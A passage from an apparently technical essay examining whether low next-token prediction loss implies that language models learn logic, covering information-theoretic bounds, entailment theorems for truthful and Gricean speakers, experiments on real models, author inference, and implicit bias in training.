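
The same limit holds for averages. If the model's loss exceeds the minimum by D nats per token, its average distance from the data, over contexts weighted by frequency, is at most √(D/2). For D = 0.02, this bound is 0.1. The distance can exceed 0.5 at no more than a fifth of positions, since otherwise the average would be above 0.1.

For a rule that the data never break, there is a sharper result. Let K be the KL divergence between whole texts, which is D times the number of tokens in a text. Let v be the probability that a text written by the model breaks the rule. Sort all texts into those that obey the rule and those that break it. The data give these groups probabilities 1 and 0, and the model gives them 1 − v and v. Sorting outcomes into groups never increases a KL divergence, so

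K ≥ 1 · ln(1 / (1 − v)), and therefore v ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

For texts of 100 tokens and an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token, K is 0.01, and at most 1% of the model's texts break the rule. This holds for any rule, including rules of logic, and the loss needs no term for it. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the guarantee is weak, because K is 1 and the limit is 63%.

Developers can measure the loss, but they do not know the entropy of human text, so they cannot calculate D, the avoidable part of the loss. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, address this problem with a checker, a small program that reads a context and the next k tokens and outputs 1 if something is wrong and 0 otherwise. It might check the steps of a calculation or a proof. The checker's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations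 and how often it does so for the real ones.

If a checker has an advantage of α, we can improve the model by multiplying the probability of every block of k tokens that the checker flags by e^(−α), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Vempala prove that applying this to suitably spaced blocks lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, that is at least 0.00025 nats per token. A slightly larger network can contain the old network, the checker and the correction. So if the best slightly larger network does not improve the loss by that much, no checker small enough to fit has an advantage of 0.1, whatever pattern it detects.

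The strongest argument that a model can learn logic by predicting text well concerns a corpus that contains only valid derivations, which a small program can verify. A model with a low enough loss on that corpus must also produce mostly valid derivations, up to k tokens long. The proof is for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each network size. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. The proven limit on the network's running time also grows faster than exponentially with k.

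Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can produce any number of true sentences like this by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A predictor has to factor the number, and no fast method for doing that is known when the primes are large. A model with limited computing power therefore could not complete every such sentence correctly, as an ideal predictor would, even though its corpus contains no errors.

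The guarantee also holds only on average over contexts drawn from the data. If the corpus contains invalid steps, a model that makes the same mistakes equally often gives the checker no advantage.

### Errors that the average hides

Suppose a context logically entails a conclusion, and that conclusion always comes next in the corpus, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.0067. The loss at that position is 5 nats. If the context accounts for one token in 100 million, this mistake adds 0.00000005 nats to the average loss. Raising the model's probability for a token that occurs once in a thousand from 0.5 to 0.500025 would reduce the average loss by the same amount.

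Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound for very rare contexts. An average divergence of 0.02 nats allows a divergence of up to 0.02/π(c) at a context of weight π(c). If the context accounts for one token in 100 million, that limit is two million nats, and the inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1,000. This bound rules nothing out, because the distance can never exceed 1. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 at this context, the average divergence would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

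But a rule of inference applies in many contexts, which together affect the loss more than any one of them does. If the places where writers draw a conclusion by modus ponens make up one token in 10,000, an error of 5 nats at each of them adds 0.0005 nats to the loss, ten thousand times as much as the single mistake. An average divergence of 0.000002 nats would keep the average distance across these places below 0.1. So the loss puts real pressure on a model to get common patterns of inference right as a group, but almost none to get a particular unusual instance right. The model can respond by learning the rule, or by learning the frequent cases and missing the others.

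Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can lose an important general ability with almost no increase in loss. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Mozart was", a model with this ability continues with a nationality. Earlier researchers had proved that an ideal predictor has this ability if the training text comes from a certain mixture of simple random sources and the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues start from that ideal predictor and change its predictions only after prompts with n examples in this format. For those prompts, they make the probabilities of the two most likely answers almost equal, with the wrong answer slightly more likely.

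The change adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss each time such a prompt occurs. Under their assumptions, the probability that ordinary text takes the form of such a prompt shrinks exponentially with n, the number of examples. If it halves with every example, the total divergence for n = 20 is at most 0.00000066 nats. So for any positive limit on the divergence, once n is large enough, some model within that limit gets the answer wrong.

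The proof depends on such prompts being very rare. In a corpus full of quizzes and lists, the same defect would raise the loss more. The proof also shows only that the defective model exists, not that training would find it, and it uses a different defective model for each number of examples. The same kind of argument works in the other direction. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) considers people who base repeated decisions on a model's predictions, and measures their regret, meaning how much worse they do than with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Any predictor that can use the full past history needs only a negligible change to guarantee low regret, even in an environment that an opponent controls. So a low loss does not show whether a model has such a property.

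A model with a lower loss can give more wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 90% of yes-or-no questions and 0.4 on the rest favours the right answer 90% of the time, and its average loss is 0.55 nats. A second model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest is right only 80% of the time, but its average loss is 0.28 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. The paper also proves that if a Transformer of a certain broad type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly with very low perplexity.

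These are worst cases, and in practice the loss is more informative than they might suggest. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ways of predicting how small language models behave on text unlike their training data. The loss on ordinary text predicted this better than effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a model's weight matrices use.

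There are also positive results for problems that are new as a whole but made of familiar steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proves that the error on a complex task is at most the sum of the errors on its individual steps, measured on familiar data, plus a term for how flexible the class of models is. A long new proof, for example, may consist entirely of common steps. The bound applies only if the steps resemble those in training, so it doesn't cover a prompt like "abaa", which has no such familiar parts.

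### The same gap in other learners

One could object that none of this is special to language models. Anyone who learns from a finite number of examples has to guess about cases they haven't seen. A curve fitted to measurements between 0 and 30 degrees could be far off at 50. Children also hear a limited number of sentences, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot learn logic.

The objection is largely right. Any loss that averages over a distribution, including squared error, is unaffected by inputs that never occur. Evidence about whether a trained model has logic therefore has to come from somewhere other than the loss. The missing guarantee is no evidence that the model lacks logic, just as the missing guarantee for children is no evidence about them.

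More data alone would not solve the problem. Mészáros and colleagues describe an idealized learner that starts with every explanation a computer could implement, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data by Bayes' theorem. Its predictions for the continuation of a single endless sequence approach the correct ones, whatever weights it started with. But when it completes a prompt outside the support, several explanations fit the data equally well, and its choice between them still depends on the starting weights, even after infinite data.

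With more training text, a next-token predictor gets closer to what people write, so if people keep making a certain mistake, the predictor more reliably learns to reproduce it. By contrast, a program trained on arguments correctly labelled as valid or invalid gets closer to logic with more data, at least on the kinds of argument its examples cover.

The loss also weights every token equally. If a 500-token text contains an argument that depends on a single "not", a model that can only guess between two options at that point has a loss of 0.69 nats there, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average per token. But the program that labels arguments can get the whole example wrong if it gets the "not" wrong.

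Cross-entropy penalizes a model much more for missing a valid conclusion than for adding an invalid one. Suppose that one valid conclusion always follows a certain context in the data. A model that gives it a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 over conclusions that do not follow has a loss of about 0.05 nats. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, Σ q ln (q/p), would be infinite, because the model gives some probability to continuations that have none in the data. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy also receive only a small penalty for this kind of error, but a classifier gives a single answer, while a language model writing out an argument risks choosing an invalid continuation at every step.

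## How text statistics can carry entailment

Writers seldom spell out every step of their reasoning, so few corpora consist of complete, valid derivations. But the frequencies with which sentences appear together in ordinary text may still contain information about entailment, because people decide what to write partly by what they believe and partly by what the reader already knows, and both depend on which sentences follow from which. If so, a model that matched those frequencies exactly would also contain that information.

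### Form, meaning and the aims of writers

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone, taking meaning to be the relation between a sentence and the world outside the text. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) quotes their conclusion that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". On their account, more text would not help, because it would only be more form. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the argument to Bender's view that it is a "category error" to credit a system with understanding meaning when it has seen only form. On that view, high test scores would not refute the argument either.

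The usual reply builds on the linguist Zellig Harris's proposal, from the 1950s, that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal its meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite J. R. Firth's slogan for this idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The same can hold for whole sentences. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who has just written "I have two cats". "One is orange" could follow, but the writer is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it. These last two continuations are rare because of what the sentences mean, and even a reader who knew no English could notice that they are rare.

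Entailment is only one part of meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential semantics, which concerns how sentences relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns what words stand for. A model could get every entailment between sentences about cats right even if nothing connected the word "cat" to the animal. If the reply to Bender and Koller works, it refutes their claim about inference but leaves their claim about reference open.

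### A theorem about truthful speakers

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen made the reply exact, starting with a very simple kind of writer, the uniformly truthful speaker. A world w is a full description of the relevant facts as a writer believes them to be, and p(w) is the share of writers who believe in w. Writers choose from a finite list of sentences, of which n(w) are true in w. A uniformly truthful speaker repeatedly picks one of these n(w) sentences at random, with repeats allowed, until it picks the end mark $, which is on the list and counts as true in every world.

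Let x(w) be 1 if the sentence x is true in w and 0 if it is false. The probability that a text begins with x followed by y is then

p(xy) = Σ p(w) · x(w) · y(w) / n(w)²

where the sum runs over all worlds. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), which means that a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

For the proof, subtract one probability from the other. Since x(w) · x(w) = x(w),

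p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w) · x(w) · (1 − y(w)) / n(w)²

If every world has some believers, each term in this sum is positive when x is true and y is false in that world, and zero otherwise. The sum is therefore zero exactly when there is no world in which x is true and y is false, which is the definition of x entailing y.

Merrill and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a man called John who has up to three cats. Suppose he is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three, and the list contains only "John has at least one cat", "John has at least two cats" and the end mark.

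| John's cats | Sentences that are true | Probability of any given pair of true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | end mark | 1 |
| 1 | "at least one", end mark | 1/4 |
| 2 | all three | 1/9 |
| 3 | all three | 1/9 |

"At least two" followed by "at least one" can occur only if John has two or three cats, so its probability is ¼ · (1/9 + 1/9) = 1/18. "At least two" said twice has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The reverse inference fails. "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has probability 1/18, but "at least one" said twice has probability ¼ · (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 17/144. The difference of 1/16 comes entirely from the world in which John has exactly one cat, which is the only counterexample to the inference.

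The ideal predictor's next-sentence probabilities contain the same information. After "at least two", it gives each of the three possible continuations a probability of 1/3. After "at least one", it gives "at least two" only 0.19 and the other two 0.40 each. It never observes John or his cats. Someone would get the same numbers by working out which worlds are still possible after the first sentence and averaging over them.

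A strong regularity can look very similar to an exact entailment. If only one John in a thousand had exactly one cat, and the other three numbers were equally common, "at least one" would still not entail "at least two". But the difference between the two probabilities would shrink from 1/16 to 1/4,000, about a third of one per cent of either. A predictor's probabilities could not distinguish the regularity from an entailment if its error were slightly larger than that.

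### Speakers who avoid the obvious

Real people do not pick true sentences at random, and they rarely say the same thing twice in a row. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also modelled writers who follow Grice's rule, by weighing what a text tells the listener against what it costs to produce. In a world w, such a speaker produces a text z with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

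The penalty c(z) might be the length of the text, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. I(z; w) is the information z gives the listener, measured as the rise in the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the true world. For example, a listener who considers all four numbers of cats equally likely gives the true one a probability of 1/4. If John has two cats, hearing "at least two" raises this to 1/2, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the listener then hears "at least one", the probability stays at 1/2, so the second statement adds no information.

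For these speakers, x entails y if the following equation holds, with an exception discussed below:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right side compares how often a speaker who has said y repeats it with how often the speaker stops. Repeating y adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. The left side compares how often a speaker says y after x with how often the speaker stops after x. If x entails y, then saying y after x adds no information either, and the two ratios are equal.

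Suppose, using invented figures, that texts stop after "John has two cats" 40% of the time and continue with "John has a cat" 0.2% of the time, a ratio of 0.005. After "John has a cat", they stop 30% of the time and repeat the sentence 0.15% of the time, which is also a ratio of 0.005. Because the ratios match, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" according to the test. "John has two cats" might follow "John has a cat" 3% of the time, a ratio of 0.1. That is twenty times the ratio for a repetition, so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats" according to the test. Unlike the first theorem, this one compares two different contexts, but it still holds for any model that matches the data in both.

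The difference between the logarithms of the two sides serves as a score. It is zero when x entails y, usually positive when y adds information, and minus infinity when y outright contradicts x, because p(xy) is then zero. The score therefore has to pass through zero again somewhere between the last two cases. Merrill and colleagues first published the theorem as an exact equivalence, then corrected it in an erratum to say that a score of zero means that x entails y or that y nearly contradicts x.

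Both theorems depend on knowing what kind of speaker produced the text. For example, the writers of the corpus about John's cats could all be liars who pick at random among the false sentences and the end mark. In their language, the first sentence could mean "John has no cats" and the second "John has fewer than two cats". If John has no cats, both sentences are true, so a liar can use only the end mark. If he has one, only the first sentence is false, so a liar can use it but not the second. If he has two or three, both are false and a liar can use either. The liars' corpus has exactly the same statistics as the honest one, but the first sentence entails the second in the liars' language, while the second entails the first in the honest writers' language.

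The text alone cannot show which of the two languages it is in. We can settle the question by assuming that people mostly say what they believe. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about people and has to come from outside the corpus. Bender and Koller are right to that extent. A model can predict the text without settling the question, because the expected text is the same in either language.

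Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a more general result that does not assume Gricean speakers. Given a fixed account of how meaning affects what people write, text probabilities determine entailments if any two languages with different entailments would produce different text probabilities. The result covers nearly every plausible account of human writers. However, it shows only that some rule for reading entailment off the probabilities exists. It does not supply the rule, which may be impossible for any computer program to carry out.

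### Why counting is not enough

One could try to apply the test without a language model by counting how often sentences follow each other in a large corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimate that for four-word sentences this would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). For ten-word sentences it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. Even then, the score could be off by up to one nat, with a one in ten chance of a larger error.

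These figures seem to be too low. The calculation assumes that a sentence becomes about 21 times rarer with every added word. Because the test requires pairs of sentences, the derivation doubles the exponent, but it later drops the factor of two. With the factor restored, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ sentences for four words and 10³² for ten.

No table of counts could hold the probabilities for every pair of sentences of ordinary length, which supports the view that prediction requires inference. A predictor could store the right frequencies for three sentences about cats without computing anything about possible worlds. But it meets almost every pair of ten-word sentences for the first time, so it can only get the probabilities right by generalising from pairs it has seen, which share patterns of entailment, among other things. *Words as Difference Makers* describes one way training could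 achieve this. A corpus contains many contexts that differ in a word or two, and by comparing what comes next, a model can learn which words make a difference.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen doubt that ordinary training makes a model accurate enough for their entailment test. The test requires the probability that someone writes y twice in a row. People almost never do this, so, as with any rare context, a model's errors there add little to the training loss.

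They tried the test on an artificial language with three worlds and seven sentences, each true in a different non-empty set of those worlds. A simulated Gricean speaker produced up to ten million texts. The score was closer to zero for entailed pairs than for others, as the theorem predicts. A model that predicted each sentence from the two before it separated the pairs better than plain counting did, and its accuracy fell less as the texts got longer. So even a very simple form of generalisation made the entailments easier to recover, though the artificial language described far fewer possible situations than real text does.

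Asher, Bhar and colleagues prove in *Limits for learning with language models* that language models cannot learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them. They focus on universal statements such as "every dog is an animal". This result and that of Merrill and colleagues could both be true, although they seem opposed, because they answer different questions. Merrill and colleagues show that entailment can be recovered from exact probabilities for a finite list of sentences, while Asher and colleagues ask what a model can acquire by training. If both results hold, the distribution of text contains information about entailment that no trained model will ever fully extract.

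### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the score to twelve models released from 2019 to 2023, with 117 million to 70 billion parameters. Most were base models, and some had been post-trained. Four of the datasets contain sentence pairs on varied subjects, labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second. These datasets range from about 2,500 pairs (RTE) to about 393,000 (MNLI). Five smaller datasets each vary one feature, such as a number or the word "or".

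The measure of success is the probability that the score puts a random entailed pair and a random other pair in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. On all four general datasets, the models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. They also beat a baseline designed to detect pairs that can be identified by sentence length alone. Models with lower loss on ordinary web text tended to do better. In one 12-billion-parameter model, performance on three of the datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training and kept improving.

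The theory predicts a lower score for entailed sentences than for informative ones, because speakers avoid redundancy. But in the models, entailed sentences had the higher score, which means they were more likely to follow their premises than other sentences were. When Merrill, Wu and colleagues used a regression to find the best weights for the four log-probabilities in the formula, the signs were also the reverse of the theory's. Leaving out the contradictions made little difference to the overall result.

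The datasets with a single varied feature give a more mixed picture:

| Premise | Entailed | Not entailed | Sign that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | reversed |
| All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | reversed |
| I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | original |
| At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | mostly original |

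The original sign works in cases where the theory is most plausible. Hardly anyone who has written "I saw James" then weakens it to "I saw James or Olivia". The example of John's cats is another such case, because it depends on numbers.

The reversed score may merely detect shared words and topics. "The street is wet" is more likely after a sentence about rain than after one about taxes, whether or not either sentence entails it. This overlap may explain much of the result on the general datasets, since the length baseline does not control for it. It explains less of the result for "Olivia saw Mia", where both continuations take one name from the premise and are otherwise identical. To rank "Mia was seen" above "Olivia was seen", a model has to be sensitive to who saw whom.

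The labels also use a looser notion of entailment than the theorem does. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that entailment in this kind of dataset is usually not strictly logical and sometimes includes what a sentence merely suggests. The test on real models therefore concerns what people would accept as following from a sentence, which is close to what writers care about but not the same as truth in every possible situation.

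To explain the reversed sign, Merrill and colleagues measured how often people write a sentence that their preceding text already entails. They took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and had two trained classifiers judge whether the first five entailed the sixth. They kept the cases on which both classifiers agreed and removed the mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A Gricean speaker who could have written something more informative would write an entailed sentence less than about once in 22,000 sentences, so the real rate is at least fifty times higher.

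About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, such as a reviewer's complaint that the fruit in a beer was "Not an orange- a lemon". Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one Wikipedia article explains why a fossil animal cannot belong to one of two groups and then concludes that it very likely belongs to the other.

Repetition does not seem to account for the reversal. Merrill and colleagues derived a version of the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, and its sign was still wrong. They think the way writers state conclusions is a more likely cause. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to understand, and if it helps the reader enough, a writer will state the conclusion even though it is redundant. To check this account, they placed irrelevant sentences between premise and conclusion, such as "James lives in Tokyo"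 between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". In the largest models, the score of the entailed sentence fell as the number of irrelevant sentences grew, as the account predicts. Smaller models were inconsistent, and Merrill and colleagues call this weak evidence. They also allow that the reversal may come from systematic errors in the models' probabilities rather than from how people write.

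If the conclusions account is right, it strengthens the case for learning logic from text more than the original theory did. Under the original theory, a model has to infer entailment from the absence of redundant sentences. Under the new one, people often write down what follows from earlier sentences, and each time they do, the loss directly rewards a model for predicting it.

Because of this reversal, someone who applied the theorem to these models would have classified most of the entailed pairs as non-entailed. Merrill and colleagues could find the right sign only because they had labelled examples, and it still varies with the type of sentence. The probabilities clearly contain information about entailment, but extracting it requires a better account of human writers than anyone has yet supplied. No published work seems to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is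 unknown whether the sign is still reversed in models that predict text much better.

### Inferring the author

The theorems allow writers to disagree to any extent, since each may believe in a different world. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that although a corpus is full of contradictions, a single document usually has one author with fairly consistent beliefs. A model that infers what sort of author wrote a document can therefore predict the rest of it better. One of his examples is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to infer what else someone who did would believe.

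Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed the propositions on list A, a third believed those on list B, and a third believed both lists, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten propositions that its author believed, with no indication of the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles and then had it write its own. Of these, 31% were consistent with an author who believed only list A and 33% with one who believed only list B. The remaining 36% mixed the two lists.

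A model can lower its loss by identifying the author. Suppose that each list has ten propositions and that the lists have none in common. A model that ignores the context gives each of the 20 propositions a probability of 1/20, for a loss of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. After five propositions from list A, by Bayes' theorem, an author of type A is 32 times as likely as one who believes both lists. If the author is of type A, a model that uses this inference has a loss of 2.32 nats on the next proposition.

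Andreas found that a simple linear classifier could read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. This is the best possible accuracy if each token stands for one proposition and the lists do not overlap, because one author in 48 believes both lists but happens to have drawn all five propositions from the same one. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for articles of type A, 89% of what it generated was of that type, so the network also used this information when generating text.

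He cites a similar finding from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Judging whether a reviewer likes a product is much simpler than working out what follows from a set of premises, so this finding supports the general mechanism more than it supports any claim about logic.

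Andreas also gives examples of the mechanism failing. In one, a version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then wrote that she always made it for them as a child. Hardly any author would believe both, so a model that had fully inferred an author would not have written this.

Inferring the author makes a predictor more consistent within a document but can make it less consistent between documents, as with the question about the herb. The inferred author also need not be logical. In the encyclopedia example, when an opening combines propositions from both lists, the best prediction is that the contradictions will continue.

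## When training finds a rule and when it finds a shortcut

Text can contain information about entailment that a model never learns. What a model learns depends partly on its inductive bias. Some of this bias, called implicit bias, comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss.

### Why a shared rule can be the cheaper fit

Suppose a toy model completes sentences about named dogs with either "an animal" or "a plant". The score for "an animal" is the sum of two weights, one for the word "dog" and one for the name, and "a plant" always scores 0. If the only training sentence is about Rex, the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The model can therefore give "an animal" a probability of 0.993 by memorising a fact about Rex (a weight of 5 for "Rex" and 0 for "dog"), by learning a rule about dogs (0 for "Rex" and 5 for "dog"), or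 by combining the two (2.5 for each).

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises each to 2.5, because a small change in either has the same effect on the training loss. The model then gives "an animal" a probability of 0.92 for a new dog called Fido, whose name has weight 0, although the training loss would be the same if that probability were 0.5.

With ten dogs in the training data, every sentence moves the weight for "dog", but only a tenth of them move the weight for any one name. When the two weights for each sentence add up to 5, "dog" has 4.55 and each name has 0.45, and Fido gets a probability of 0.989. Memorising all ten dogs separately would take ten weights of 5, whose squares add up to 250. The squares add up to 25 for the pure rule and 22.7 for the mixture that gradient descent finds, which is the smallest possible sum. The more cases a rule covers, the smaller its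 sum of squared weights is compared with that of memorising each case.

None of this depends on the rule being true. If all ten dogs are brown and every sentence mentions the color, the model gives "brown" as much weight as "dog", about 2.4 each. It then assigns a probability of 0.92 to a brown table being an animal.

The bias is much harder to calculate in real networks. It presumably also explains why the small Transformer followed a counting rule after 43.7% of ungrammatical prompts, where the loss did not constrain its predictions.

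### Living in Japan and speaking Japanese

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out this bias for a case that looks more like inference: out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in separate documents. In an example from *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the earlier paper, a model trains on three separate sentences, "Jone lives in Japan", "Jone speaks Japanese" and "Mike lives in Japan". The test is whether the model continues "Mike speaks" with "Japanese", even though no training sentence mentions Mike's language and the prompt contains none of the facts.

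The model that Huang and colleagues analysed is a Transformer cut down to a single layer. In Ma and colleagues' version of it, the score of an answer a after a person s and a relation r is

score(a) = ½ (W[a, s] + W[a, r])

W is a table of numbers with a row for each answer and a column for each person and each relation. The column for "speaks" can have larger entries for languages than for countries, but it is the same for everybody, so the choice of language has to come from Mike's column. The model therefore gets the answer right only if W[Japanese, Mike] is larger than the entries for other languages in that column, but no training sentence has Mike's language as its answer.

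A Transformer stores W as the product of two matrices, called the output and value matrices. In effect, each answer and each person has a list of numbers, and W[a, s] is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Huang and colleagues trained one model with the two factors and another with W as a single matrix. Both models can represent exactly the same tables if the lists are long enough, but only the model with separate factors learned to draw the conclusion.

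Training on the sentence "Mike lives in Japan" moves Mike's list towards the one for "Japan". Training on sentences about Jone and the other people who live in Japan and speak Japanese has already moved the lists for "Japan" and "Japanese" closer together, since both must give high scores with the same people. Moving Mike's list towards "Japan" therefore also moves it towards "Japanese". In the single matrix, W[Japan, Mike] and W[Japanese, Mike] are separate numbers, so raising one doesn't change the other.

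The way a model stores its weights affects which solutions count as small. Suppose a model has a weight w. If it stores w directly, the natural measure of size is w². If it stores w as a product u · v, the measure is u² + v², which is at least 2|w| and can equal it. Similarly, storing a matrix as a product of two matrices leads from the sum of its squared entries to its nuclear norm. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns at right angles to one another, each with rows that are all multiples of one row. The strengths of these patterns are the singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. It tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

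A table with one missing entry is enough to show the effect:

| | Japan | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Jone | 1 | 1 |
| Mike | 1 | x |

For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²). It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are identical and one pattern covers both. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore fills the gap with "Mike speaks Japanese", while a preference for a small sum of squares leaves it empty.

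In the real problem, the model only has to score right answers above wrong ones, without matching fixed entries. Once it ranks every right answer first, larger weights still lower the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their proportions settle. Huang and colleagues proved that in the factored model these proportions approach those of the table with the smallest nuclear norm among all tables that score each right answer at least 1 above each wrong one. The proof assumes fixed attention and small training steps. Strictly, it guarantees only that the proportions approach those of a point that meets the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. Whether the model then draws the conclusion depends only on the share of people for whom the training text gives both home and language.

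This bears on Højer's view that the invariances of language models come from the data and not from the architecture. The two models have the same data, loss and set of possible functions, and differ only in whether one matrix is written as a product of two, but that difference determines whether the model generalises. Researchers often merge the two matrices to simplify their proofs, so a limit proved for the merged version may not hold for real Transformers.

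The algebra treats words as arbitrary symbols, so replacing "speaks Japanese" with "codes in Java" changes nothing. If everyone from Mike's country in the training text codes in Java, the model will conclude that Mike does too. Huang and colleagues tested this on five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They invented names, sorted them into five groups, and gave each group one fact and one implication. They trained the models on the facts for everyone but on the implications for only a fifth of the people, as few as four per group. One set of implications was true (people in Paris speak French). Another reshuffled the cities and languages, and the other three used made-up links from countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to music.

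The test measured how highly the model ranked the right implication for the remaining people among ten candidates, the five facts and the five implications. A rank of 0 means the model put it first.

| Model | True city and language | Reshuffled city and language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
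| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that recognised the right kind of answer but guessed among the five would average 2. By that standard, the models learned the made-up link in 17 of 20 cases, though some only narrowly, and Qwen-2 failed badly in two. The first column is less impressive than it looks, because all five models had presumably learned that Parisians speak French before the experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the true link was easier.

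They call the made-up conclusions hallucinations, which seems a little harsh. The links had no exceptions in the new sentences, and a person who heard about four people from one town, all of them Java programmers, might guess the same about the next. But people also know that a town doesn't cause its residents to use a particular programming language, and the bias towards a small nuclear norm doesn't encode that knowledge. The model infers a rule from examples by induction, then applies it to a new case. The second step resembles modus ponens, but the conclusion is only as good as the rule, which comes from how often two things occurred together.

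### Rules that arrive late

Inferring Mike's language takes one step from a stored fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer from scratch to study conclusions that need two stored facts. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000 basic facts of the form "the mother of A is B". Chaining two of these facts gives about 800,000 conclusions, such as "the employer of the mother of A is C". The training text contained the basic facts and a large share of these conclusions, and the test used conclusions that were not in the training text.

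After about 14,000 training steps, the model's accuracy was over 99% on its training text but had never exceeded 9.2% on the test conclusions. Most developers would have stopped there, but Wang and colleagues kept training for roughly 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on the test conclusions rose to nearly 100%. When a model fits its training data early and generalises much later, researchers call it grokking.

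The argument from the ten dogs example suggests an explanation. A list of conclusions needs an entry for each of several hundred thousand items, while a procedure that looks up one fact and then another needs little beyond the 40,000 basic facts. The list is quick to learn, but the procedure can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so training that continues to favour small weights slowly replaces the list with the procedure. Consistent with this, the change came sooner when there were more conclusions per basic fact, and the total amount of data mattered much less.

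But Wang and colleagues had kept some basic facts out of every chained conclusion in training, and the model never learned to apply the rule to those facts, however long they trained it. They examined the network and found that it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs a second copy of a fact in the upper layers to use it as the second step. Training did not create that copy for facts that never served as the second step. The model did generalise to held-out facts when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, because it can look up both ages in the same layers and needs only one copy of each.

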